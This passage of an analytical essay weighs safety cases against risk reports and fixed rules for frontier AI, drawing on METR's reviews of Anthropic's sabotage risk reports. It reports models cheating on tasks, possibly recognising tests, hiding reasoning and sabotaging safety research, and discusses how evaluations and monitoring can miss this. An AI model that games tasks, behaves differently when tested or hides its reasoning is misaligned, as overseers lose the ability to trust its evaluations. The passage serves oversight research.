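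Goemans and colleagues attach defeaters to many of these claims themselves. The table gives some of the main ones.

| Part of the argument | What the developer claims | Why a reviewer might doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios | The list includes the easiest harmful attacks | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| Proxy tasks | A system that fails the exercises could not help with the real attack | Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the system does badly; separate scores may miss what skills achieve in combination |
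| Test results | The evaluators drew out the system's full ability | Attackers may have better training data or unpublished tools |
| Novel attacks | The developer would notice a new kind of attack and respond in time | Harm may spread too fast, and shutting a product down costs the developer money |

### Attacking the argument

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) distinguish three types of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence for the claim. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence, even if accepted, doesn't support the claim.

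Suppose that apprentices solve 15 of 40 discovery exercises and the model solves two. If a security researcher then shows the same model finding serious weaknesses in real industrial software, this rebuts the claim that the model lacks the ability, and the developer probably has to abandon that argument. If a reviewer instead reads the transcripts and finds that a faulty tool crashed half the runs, the score is unreliable and the developer has to repeat the test. A third critic might accept the score as accurate but point out that the evaluators never trained the model on examples of success, so a capable model might also have scored two. With a written argument, each critic can ask for something different, rather than all three saying only that they do not trust the tests.

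Even thorough evaluators might not elicit all of a model's capabilities. Goemans and colleagues note that a government's hackers could have a private database of software vulnerabilities and use it to train the model better than any evaluator could. They propose a cautious pass mark, so that a model that passes would stay below the dangerous level even if others improved it somewhat. This is sensible, but the size of the margin is still open to dispute, and the template gives no figure.

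A missing scenario is harder to deal with. "Uplift" in the template means raising an attacker to a higher tier of skill. If a criminal gang that already knows how to break into companies uses a model to attack a thousand of them instead of ten, that doesn't count as uplift, because the gang has gained no skill. Every test in the case could be sound and the developer would still have missed the danger. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the template leaves out systems that attack on their own initiative. They suggest that dealing with uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the central difficulty for frontier AI safety cases. A reader of Anthropic's first risk report had a similar complaint, and proposed in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that future reports include a section on "Risks Not Considered".

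Critics have used the template as its authors hoped. Feakins and colleagues criticize the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks" for resting directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. The evidence consists of monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the system offline. The objection seems right. A further problem is that monitoring and shutdown would limit the damage from a new kind of attack but do not show that the system is unable to carry one out. The developer has put a safeguards argument into an inability case, so a reviewer should ask for the tests that a safeguards argument needs.

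Barrett and colleagues had already tried to fill in the missing argument, using made-up details. Its premises are that the developer can detect a novel attack, revise its safety case and take the system offline within seven days, and that no past novel attack has caused more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection. The conclusion is that an AI-enabled attack will not either. Writing the reasoning out this way makes its weaknesses easy to see. The seven-day figure is based on each stage starting the moment the previous one ends. Staff may have rehearsed the emergency plan successfully and still hesitate to use it when a shutdown would cost the company a lot of money. And it is not obvious why the damage done by past attackers should be an upper limit on the damage an AI system could do. Barrett and colleagues raise the first two doubts, and say that the fragment is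 not a strong argument.

### How Assurance 2.0 handles doubts

Barrett and colleagues took their method from *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a proposal to make safety cases more rigorous. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who research software safety, think traditional cases make doubts too easy to overlook. They want the person writing a case to search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong, and record them in the case, much as engineers keep a log of hazards.

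Bloomfield and Rushby's first demand is that the smaller claims in a safety case guarantee the larger one wherever possible. In many safety cases the smaller claims merely suggest it. Meeting the demand forces the author to write down whatever is missing. For example, an author who relies on three checks to show that a test was sound must add and support a side-claim that nothing else could have spoiled the test. An author who cannot yet close a gap can insert a placeholder claim meaning "something missing here". The placeholder has no supporting evidence, so readers can see that the step is unfinished.

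They also ask whether the evidence would look different if the claim were false. One of the measures they discuss compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, P(e | c), with its probability if the claim is false, P(e | not c):

weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

The resulting weight is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the claim is that a model cannot hack, the evidence is that it failed the exercises, and an incapable model would fail 95% of the time. If the evaluators made little effort, a capable model might fail 60% of the time, giving a weight of 0.23. If they made a great effort, a capable model might fail 5% of the time, and the weight rises to 0.90, even though the test score is the same. These probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly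 recommend rough judgements such as "low" or "high" over figures. The method is useful because an author has to consider how a dangerous model would have scored.

Once somebody raises a defeater, the safety case's author needs to answer it. The author can show that it is mistaken, or change the system or the safety case so that it no longer applies. If some doubt remains, the author records it and somebody decides whether it is small enough to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case "indefeasible" when its authors have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Nobody can be sure of having thought of everything, so in practice this judgement depends on how thoroughly people have searched for doubts.

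Authors can also abuse a list of defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about "confidence-inflating" ones, presumably objections that are easy to answer and make a case look well tested. It recommends recording why each defeater was included and, especially, why it was dismissed. Suppose a developer dismisses the objection that attackers have better training data. A reviewer can't check a note that says only "considered and rejected", but if the developer writes that it trained the model on the best data a government agency could supply, the reviewer can ask the agency whether that is true.

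Turning all this into a single level of confidence has gone less well. Barrett and colleagues found that 95% confidence in a seven-component fragment of the cyber case required about 99.3% confidence in each component. At 99.3% each, 50 independent components would give only about 70% confidence overall. A real case may do better if several separate arguments support the same claim, since the others may still hold if one fails. In interviews that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

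Barrett and colleagues also tried to estimate how likely each of the template's defeaters was to hold, using 50 simulated experts that were all copies of one small OpenAI model. The panel gave 71% to the worry that cyber risks may outpace monitoring, and 19% to the worry that models scheme to get round the evaluators' training. The answers barely changed when the exercise was repeated, but this shows only that the model is consistent. The panel had done well on 100 ordinary forecasting questions whose answers eventually become known, but a forecast that "evaluators may bias tasks under pressure" is hard to check in the same way. Such estimates might help a developer decide which doubt to investigate first, which is how the researchers use them, but they would be a poor reason to dismiss one.

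### A written case that nobody can read

A developer could follow all of this advice and still keep the document private. Its own staff would probably benefit from having made the argument explicit, but nobody else could contest it.

Outsiders can contest a case only if someone who did not write it and does not gain from the release can see both the argument and the evidence. A summary is not enough, because the faulty tool in the earlier example shows up only in the transcripts. The reviewer also needs enough expertise to recognise a bad test and the right to ask for a better one. The developer should have to answer all objections in writing, including the ones it rejects. The person who decides on the release should see any objections that remain unresolved and be able to refuse the release because otherwise the review is only advisory.

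Publication would help, but a reviewer can do most of this without it. There are good reasons to withhold parts of a case. For example, a full account of which hacking exercises a model passed, and with what tools, could help criminals. Buhl and colleagues concede that safety cases may not be fully public and may be long and technical, whereas rules are usually public, fairly short and clear-cut. This is a disadvantage of goal-based regulation. Anyone can check whether a landowner has put up a required fence, but the public may have to trust a regulator's opinion of a safety case it has never seen. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the regulator could publish guidance on how it reviews cases, explain individual decisions and submit to audits.

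*Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, by Ryan Greenblatt, makes proposals for risk reports that would suit safety cases too. A company would publish its policy on what it removes from the public version of a report. Named outside experts with no financial interest in the company would check what was removed against the policy and say publicly whether the removals hide important evidence of risk. The experts could also ask for more information and comment on the level of risk, and the company could respond before publication. Greenblatt is not sure that outsiders would judge better than employees at companies with strong safety teams. But the public can more easily criticise a company for turning away a particular reviewer than for how it staffs an internal team whose membership may be secret.

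### Confirmation bias

All of this assumes that writing a safety case does not distort people's judgement. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the best-known critic of that assumption and has written several papers against the way industries use safety cases, including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises the objection that people who start by presuming a system is safe look for evidence that supports this and tend to ignore evidence that does not. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae describes Leveson's worry that regulators, who should act as adversaries, also adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence.

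With the cyber template, for example, a team asked to show that a model cannot hack might record a low score without checking it, but spend a week looking for a mistake if the score is high. Even if nobody lied, the team would mostly correct errors that made the model look dangerous. Barrett and colleagues, who support safety cases, accept that writing one is an example of motivated reasoning and can distort developers' judgement of their own systems.

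Greenblatt thinks the problem is worse at AI companies, because a company that could not make a good case would very likely go ahead anyway. The document would then not affect the decision, and its writers would mainly face pressure to make the company look good. Greenblatt admits that people writing a risk report would also feel pressure to play down concerns, but thinks it helps to ask them for the strongest arguments on both sides.

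The 2006 Nimrod crash is the best-known example for the objection. The aircraft had a safety case. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss and described a "culture of paper safety". Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, found that those involved widely assumed an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway.

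Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases and dismiss some of the other criticisms as resting on false premises, call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Other engineers doubt that safety cases are especially prone to it. Peter Ladkin, replying to Rae, asked why the engineers who review designs in civil aviation do not suffer from it just as badly. According to a message in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), a related discussion on the same list, Leveson's point is that people wrongly conclude that a system is safe more often under a safety case regime than under one where they tick off specific measures. One engineer in that discussion reports from experience that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both kinds of regime, and sees no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases. The discussion contains opinions on this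 comparison but no data.

With or without a safety case, an AI developer wants to release its model, and its staff are tempted to stop testing after a reassuring result. Writing the argument down may strengthen that motive by giving people a conclusion to defend, but it also leaves a record that someone with a different motive can attack. The objection is therefore strong when only a safety case's authors and their managers read it, and considerably weaker when a hostile reader can stop the release. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay similarly argues that the situation is different if someone really evaluates the cases and a company cannot continue with questionable work.

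### Independent challenge and risk cases

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* replies to Leveson that a good safety case also examines why the system may be unsafe. Feakins and colleagues similarly answer Greenblatt that a document that only confirms what the company already believes is a safety case done badly. These replies describe good practice fairly, but they do not explain how to get it from a company that would prefer a document confirming its beliefs. The Nimrod safety case was done badly even though its industry had plenty of advice available.

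Giving somebody else the job of finding faults is more promising. Barrett and colleagues recommend "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the developer, whose explicit goal is to find flaws in its reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that competent outside reviewers are a good defence, but say they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end. By then the developer has chosen its tests and probably announced a launch date. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want safety-case writers to look for counter-evidence at every step, and suggest that a separate team could write a "countercase" arguing that the top claim is false.

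The countercase team has the easier job because it needs only one strong defeater to refute the claim, while the developer has to answer all of them. But Bloomfield and Rushby warn that a team working entirely on its own might produce a different structure and objections that don't address the original case. They suggest starting from the developer's argument and reversing it, so that the other team has to prove each defeater the developer says it has dealt with. In the cyber example, the second team would try to show that attackers do have better training data, or that staff would not follow the emergency plan.

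The risk case that Clymer and colleagues recommend is close to this. Feakins and colleagues point out that the Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases. They also object that risk cases were originally meant to replace the safety case, and that Clymer and colleagues cover the idea only briefly.

The history counts for less than it seems to. The proposal came from Haddon-Cave's report on the Nimrod. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the report set out six principles for risk cases, including that they should be succinct, home-grown and easy to understand. Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of the report's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, so the ministry did not reject the criticism behind the idea. According to Feakins and colleagues, it turned down a replacement for the safety case, whereas Clymer and colleagues want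 a second document that reviewers would read alongside the first. A ministry could sensibly refuse a replacement and still benefit from hearing an opponent. Feakins and colleagues do not give the ministry's reasons, which would matter more than the decision itself. If officials thought that an argument for danger would be as one-sided as an argument for safety, their objection would apply to AI as well, although a decision-maker who hears both sides is better placed to allow for it.

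A risk case also needs its own evidence. If its writers can use only the developer's test results, they can reinterpret those results but can say little about a danger the developer never tested for. In the cyber example, they would need access to the model to find out whether an experienced gang could use it to attack a thousand companies at once.

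## What outside reviewers found in developers' published safety arguments

The cyber template describes an imaginary system, so no company had a product to defend. Since October 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published several arguments that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed some of them.

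Anthropic calls these documents risk reports, but they are built much like safety cases. The first, a pilot by Anthropic (2025), concerns Claude Opus 4 and the danger of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The top claim is that this risk is "very low, but not completely negligible". Three claims support it:

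- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when somebody tells it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

The report then goes through nine routes to disaster, such as a model tampering with safety research, and explains why each is unlikely. Anthropic was "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and "reasonably confident" in the overall assessment, but its staff could not agree on a probability.

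METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on much more than the public could see. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, samples of test data, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. METR also questioned staff in writing and on calls. However, it could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had grown between models, and it was able to interview only one employee as a check on the company's official answers.

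### A false assumption found and corrected

Opus 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic relied partly on that text to argue that staff would notice any bad intentions. The text is good evidence only if training has not taught the model to omit alarming thoughts. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected the argument to depend on, including that training had not directly penalised the model for reasoning about deception or scheming.

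Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). In the published version, Anthropic acknowledges that training probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning, and adds that it had moved away from this kind of training in two newer models. It also says that drafting the report and working with both review teams supported changes to training.

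This is a very strong example for proponents because the developer believed something false about its own model, the belief supported a safety claim, and a specific question led to its correction. But METR, not Anthropic, wrote the assumption down, so the episode is better evidence for having a reviewer list assumptions than for trusting developers to list their own. An outsider with only the public text would also have been unlikely to discover the mistake.

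Other corrections were less dramatic. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three significant and nine minor. METR calls an issue significant if it makes a claim meaningfully less certain without overturning the report's main conclusion. These totals don't show exactly how many issues were corrected, because METR also added some between versions.

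Writing the report exposed problems before any reviewer saw it. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, recalls that a file-permissions problem nobody had been tracking turned out to matter for two or three of the nine routes. The team had also planned to argue separately that the model was unable to do serious harm, that it was not inclined to, and that Anthropic would stop it, with each argument nearly sufficient alone. When they assessed a real model, they found that none of the three was strong enough.

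None of this affected the release of Opus 4, which had been available since May 2025. Anthropic's policy didn't require the report, because the model was below the threshold at which the company had promised to write one.

### Objections that Anthropic left standing

METR agreed with the pilot's conclusion but disputed some of the steps. For example, Anthropic had judged that certain kinds of sabotage would take complex actions, but METR could not tell why Anthropic thought this applied to tampering with safety research or with training data. If either were simple, Opus 4's trouble with complex tasks would be much less reassuring.

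The more persistent objection concerned evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason alone, in which case its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere. METR thought Anthropic had overstated how far it could rule this out, although Opus 4's limited abilities made the problem less worrying.

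The same objection came up with Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, a later model. Anthropic sent METR a draft on 11 February 2026 and a revised text on 3 March, and METR wrote a version of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) for each. The table gives Anthropic's four main supporting claims and METR's verdicts.

| Claim about Opus 4.6 | METR on the February text | METR on the March text |
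|---|---|---|
| Models trained by Anthropic's current methods are relatively unlikely to have coherent, dangerous goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| Anthropic's assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agree | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Limits on its hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Agree | Agree |

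The first row shows a successful revision. In its draft, Anthropic had looked for the origin of dangerous goals mainly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR objected that such goals could also arise earlier in training, and withdrew the objection after Anthropic changed the text. In all, Anthropic's revision removed two significant issues and six minor ones, and METR (2026) expected the public report to have the same content as the revised text.

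The third claim stayed in doubt. METR expected that models could recognise Anthropic's artificial scenarios, and it wanted Anthropic to measure how often this happened and how it changed the models' behaviour. METR also had examples of bad behaviour that the assessment had missed. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, against five for its predecessor, though it had not checked the two models in the same way. METR reasoned that if Anthropic's assessment missed minor misconduct, it might also have missed something worse.

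Answering an objection like this takes new experiments, so it is not surprising that three weeks of revision did not settle it. Another objection could have been resolved by adding one sentence. The pilot had listed the conditions under which its conclusion would also hold for later models. One was that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale, since such a developer might have weaker safeguards. The 2026 report omitted this condition. METR asked for it in February and was still asking in March.

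These disputes offer some support for goal-based safety cases, because METR could identify which claim it doubted and what evidence would change its mind. But Anthropic did not have to resolve them and could publish the same conclusion without changing the disputed claim. Bowman and colleagues said they did not endorse every concern raised in the pilot and preferred to publish rather than wait for consensus. That is reasonable for a voluntary exercise, but a regulator would need the power to reject a safety case with unresolved disputes.

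METR dropped several objections after Anthropic privately sent it information that was not in the report, so members of the public who notice the same gaps still cannot see the answers. In one case, Anthropic told METR that a test of the model's ability to carry out suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the true score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

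### A conclusion accepted on other evidence

METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic's argument therefore accounted for only part of METR's confidence, and for even less of it in METR's next review.

That review covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, on the danger that a model could automate scientific research and so speed up the development of something catastrophic. The argument, as METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes it, ran roughly as follows:

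- In an internal survey, none of 16 staff believed that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.
- Opus 4.6 is therefore not close to fully automating AI research.
- AI research is an early proxy for other fields, so the model is not close to automating those either.
- The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is therefore very low.

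METR found fault with every step. The most reassuring answer on the survey form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result if all 16 people had put the chance at 45%. Five of them had first given a more worrying answer. Three thought a replacement likely, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of the conversations. It had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure, but it noted that people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. Anthropic had also counted one of the five as a no, although that person never directly answered the question.

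The later steps also had gaps. AI could greatly accelerate research without automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction. Anthropic also gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other fields, such as research on biological weapons. METR thought that order was likely but lacked the expertise to check it.

METR (2026) said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only the report's evidence. It agreed anyway, because its own tests had since shown limits to Opus 4.6's abilities and nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field. METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer and dropped that objection from an updated review, but most of its other objections remained.

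Proponents can point out that the written argument helped METR explain what was wrong, since an unexplained announcement that the risk was very low would have contained no survey to criticise. But the argument did not justify the conclusion, and METR had to supply better evidence than the developer had provided.

Part of METR's evidence also came from months of uneventful use after release, so it would not have been available to anyone deciding whether to release the model. A developer also cannot reuse that record for a more capable system. METR notes that its review does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

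### Risk reports and safety cases

Bowman and colleagues called their pilot a "risk report" rather than a "safety case" because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that they had reached a level fixed in advance. Bowman adds that AI safety lacks the rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics that the term "safety case" implies in other industries. Even so, Bowman considers the pilot the first document from a frontier developer that could reasonably be called a safety case for loss of control.

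The reports mainly lack an objective that defines what counts as safe enough. METR complained that Anthropic never gave even a rough idea of how much misbehaviour would count against its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous goals. Without such a standard, a reviewer can dispute the evidence but can't easily say that the system has failed.

Anthropic's ratings also have no pass mark. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its August 2026 risk report after incidents in cybersecurity tests, but said its arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a more worrying rating than it thought its arguments required. But a safety case would have required someone to decide whether "low" still met the objective.

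Ryan Greenblatt would move further away from safety cases than Anthropic has. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes a risk report that would cover security incidents, broken commitments and interviews with staff, and would not have to state a level of risk. Besides the worry about biased authors, Greenblatt argues that experts disagree so much about the dangers of powerful AI that collecting evidence is more useful than defending one conclusion. Greenblatt also thinks it would not be enough to check whether a company has followed its own safety framework, because current frameworks are extremely weak and vague.

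Joshua Clymer, who led Clymer et al. (2024), also prefers risk reports for the near term, mostly for political reasons. Safety cases take more work than risk reports and set stricter conditions for AI development to proceed, and Clymer thinks their history of long documents and slow reviews makes them unattractive in the United States. Clymer would rather have companies disclose the risks they observe than try to convince everyone that their systems are safe, and expects safety cases to be useful mostly for helping researchers think more clearly.

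Greenblatt considers a counterargument that seems important. Evidence about advanced AI will probably be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for more. Sparse evidence is a reason to stop if the public asks whether a company can demonstrate safety, but it sounds like a reason to continue if the public asks whether anyone has compelling evidence of danger. Greenblatt accepts that developers should carry the burden of proof, but doubts that a failed safety case would change much.

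In its review of the research-automation argument, METR found that the risk was very low but that Anthropic had not shown this. Under a rule that presumes danger until the developer shows otherwise, Anthropic's failure to show it would have been enough to send the document back. For a reader who only wants the best estimate of the risk, METR's finding that the risk was very low matters more. Preferring risk reports makes sense while no regulator can refuse a release, because a company would probably release the model anyway and honest information is then the most that outsiders can get. That reasoning is much weaker for a legislature that could give a regulator the power to refuse.

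These reviews suggest that outsiders could also find faults in safety cases, because METR found faults by examining the claims and evidence Anthropic had set out, and a safety case would set these out at least as fully. The reviews are weaker evidence of how developers would behave under regulation. Anthropic had little to lose by admitting a mistake in a pilot that its policy did not require. If an admission could delay a product, the company might concede less and share less with its reviewer. A regulator could also insist on answers to the objections that Anthropic left unresolved, so regulation might lead developers to correct more faults or fewer.

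These documents leave Greenblatt's version of a risk report mostly untested, because Anthropic's reports defend a conclusion. The reports are therefore open to much of the bias that Greenblatt fears from safety cases.

### How much three reviews can show

One developer wrote all three arguments and one organisation reviewed them. In October 2025 Bowman and colleagues knew of no complete case of this kind from another frontier developer. A company that volunteers for criticism is probably more willing than most to act on it, so the reviews are weak evidence of how a reluctant company would respond to a legal duty. They do show that an outside reviewer with good access can find a false assumption that a relatively careful developer had accepted.

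METR was not fully independent of Anthropic either. Anthropic could veto publication of both 2026 reviews, a right that METR wants to end. The veto probably did not hide much, because METR was free to say that a review was under way and Anthropic let it publish the finding that the evidence was inadequate. Still, METR depends on Anthropic's goodwill for access, which gives it a reason to be gentle.

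METR also accepted the top claim every time, and every review appeared after the model was already in public use. As a result, nobody has yet seen what happens when a reviewer concludes, before a release, that the developer is wrong about the risk. Perhaps the models really posed very little risk, in which case there was no dangerous release to stop.

Outside review also remains optional. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, in which Anthropic raised its rating of the risk.

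## Why fixed technical requirements would go out of date

METR and Anthropic argued for weeks over whether particular pieces of evidence were good enough. A legislature could avoid most of that work by writing a list of tests and safeguards into law and sending inspectors to check that developers had used them. Proponents of safety cases think the list would soon be out of date, for these reasons:

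- Nobody yet knows which measures reliably make frontier AI safe.
- The technology changes faster than governments can amend their rules.
- An outdated rule does harm, because it locks in a weak practice or makes companies waste effort.
- A safety goal survives these changes, since it names no particular technology.

Buhl and colleagues argue briefly that a regulator should set the goal and have each developer justify its own means. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) make the argument more fully in *From Principles to Rules*. They call a broad requirement such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" a principle, which serves the same purpose as a goal.

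As an example of a specific rule, Schuett and colleagues imagine a law requiring developers to fine-tune their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training rewards the model for giving the kind they prefer. Much of the work on teaching models to refuse harmful requests relied on this technique. But the same chapter cites research from 2024 suggesting that changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally may be more effective. The law might therefore have required developers to use an inferior technique.

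Schuett and colleagues have the same worry about tests for dangerous abilities, which they call more art than science. The best way to bring out an ability can differ a lot between models, so a fixed protocol might work well on one developer's model but miss dangerous abilities in another's.

All this describes the middle of 2024, and the claim that rules would go out of date was a prediction. One way to check it is to take measures that later had problems and ask what a sensible legislator would have written two years earlier.

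### Training-compute thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and on models trained mainly on biological data with more than 10^23. The European Union's AI Act applies extra duties from 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, May 2024) argued that compute was then the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks.

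That correlation weakens over time. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an Institute for Law & AI article, Winter and Bullock point out that the cost of training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021, as chips became cheaper and algorithms more efficient. Developers have since found that models also give much better answers when they compute for longer while responding, and a count of training operations leaves that out. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* therefore argues that such thresholds may not stay useful.

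By October 2025, a computation threshold set in October 2023 would still have required reports on the largest training runs, but not from a developer that had reached the same abilities with a tenth of the computation. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that set such a threshold, so it was not in force long enough to show how well it would have worked after two years.

The US threshold for supercomputer exports was in place long enough to go out of date. In 1991 the government restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so the government raised the figure to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. It raised the figure three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million, more than 400 times the original.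 By then the figure hardly mattered, because anyone could link ordinary computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. Although the government could raise the threshold fairly quickly, it took until 2006 to replace the measure itself. Winter and Bullock count nearly seven years in which the controls no longer served their purpose.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* gives a good defence of compute thresholds. A regulator can use a threshold as a first filter to choose which models to evaluate, then use the evaluation to decide whether a developer may release the model. Heim and Koessler also proposed using thresholds to identify models, and a threshold can be useful for that even if it is imperfect.

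This defence is awkward for proponents of safety cases too, because a goal-based law must also specify which developers have to write one. Limiting the law to "frontier" models does not solve the problem, since Winter and Bullock note that "frontier" is itself a stand-in for models that could be dangerous. If the threshold is too low, some developers write unnecessary safety cases, but if it is too high, a dangerous model has none. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, thresholds may also encourage companies to build more efficient but less transparent models. Goal-based regulation therefore keeps at least one technical rule that will go out of date, and the regulator needs the power to change it or to add a model by name.

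### A coding test that lost its value

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024, and developers soon began reporting their scores on it whenever they released a model. OpenAI tracks this kind of ability under its safety framework, so a regulator could easily have chosen the test for a rule.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended using a different test. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI checked whether the remaining problems were too hard for the models or faulty. It examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about one in six. OpenAI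 also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training.

Faulty tests make a capable model look weaker than it is, which is dangerous if the law treats a low score as a sign of safety. A model that has already seen the answers looks stronger than it is, so its developer might have to add safeguards the model does not need.

A rule written in February 2024 might have named the original SWE-bench, which included some tasks that were impossible to complete. The newer version, SWE-bench Verified, did not exist yet. A rule written at the end of 2024 would probably have named SWE-bench Verified, and developers would now have to report a score that the test's publisher has rejected.

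A safety case that relied on the same score would be weakened just as much, but its developer would have to find better evidence or withdraw the claim, whereas a developer under the rule could go on reporting the number. Developers could abuse the freedom to change their evidence by dropping a test when the results became embarrassing. OpenAI gave detailed reasons for its decision, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that runs the test itself, also labels it "Flawed". A reviewer should expect an explanation at least as detailed as OpenAI's when a developer abandons a test.

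### When a model can hack

In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues thought evaluations strongly suggested that AI systems at the time could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. The natural argument to make, including for cyber-attacks, was therefore an inability argument, which holds that a system is not capable of causing a catastrophe.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. In June Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding flaws was unclear. The same month Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model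 of the same class, to the general public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

By then, nobody could have argued convincingly that such a model was too weak to help an attacker. Any case for releasing it had to rest on safeguards, and releasing it to a few selected organisations required a different argument from releasing it to the public.

If a rule written in April 2024 had told developers to test for hacking ability and report the results, Anthropic could have complied without doing anything about what it found. A ban on models above a certain level of ability would have kept Mythos Preview from the organisations that used it for defence. A more careful rule might have required developers to add safeguards to any model above that level, but it would probably have named safeguards known in 2024, such as training the model to refuse. Buhl and colleagues observed that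 year that users could easily get round refusals with jailbreaks.

Under a goal-based rule, the objective could have stayed the same through both releases while the argument for meeting it changed. This is the proponents' best example. But only about two months separated the restricted release from the public one, so a regulator would have had to judge an unfamiliar kind of argument quickly. Anthropic had no legal duty to write a safety case, so its response shows that a developer can adapt in time, but not that a regulator could keep up.

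### When a model stops showing its reasoning

Anthropic's argument about Opus 4 relied partly on the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. This approach seemed promising in 2024, when Clymer and colleagues rated it among the three best arguments a developer might use, based on how practical each was, how strong it could be and how well it would work for very powerful systems.

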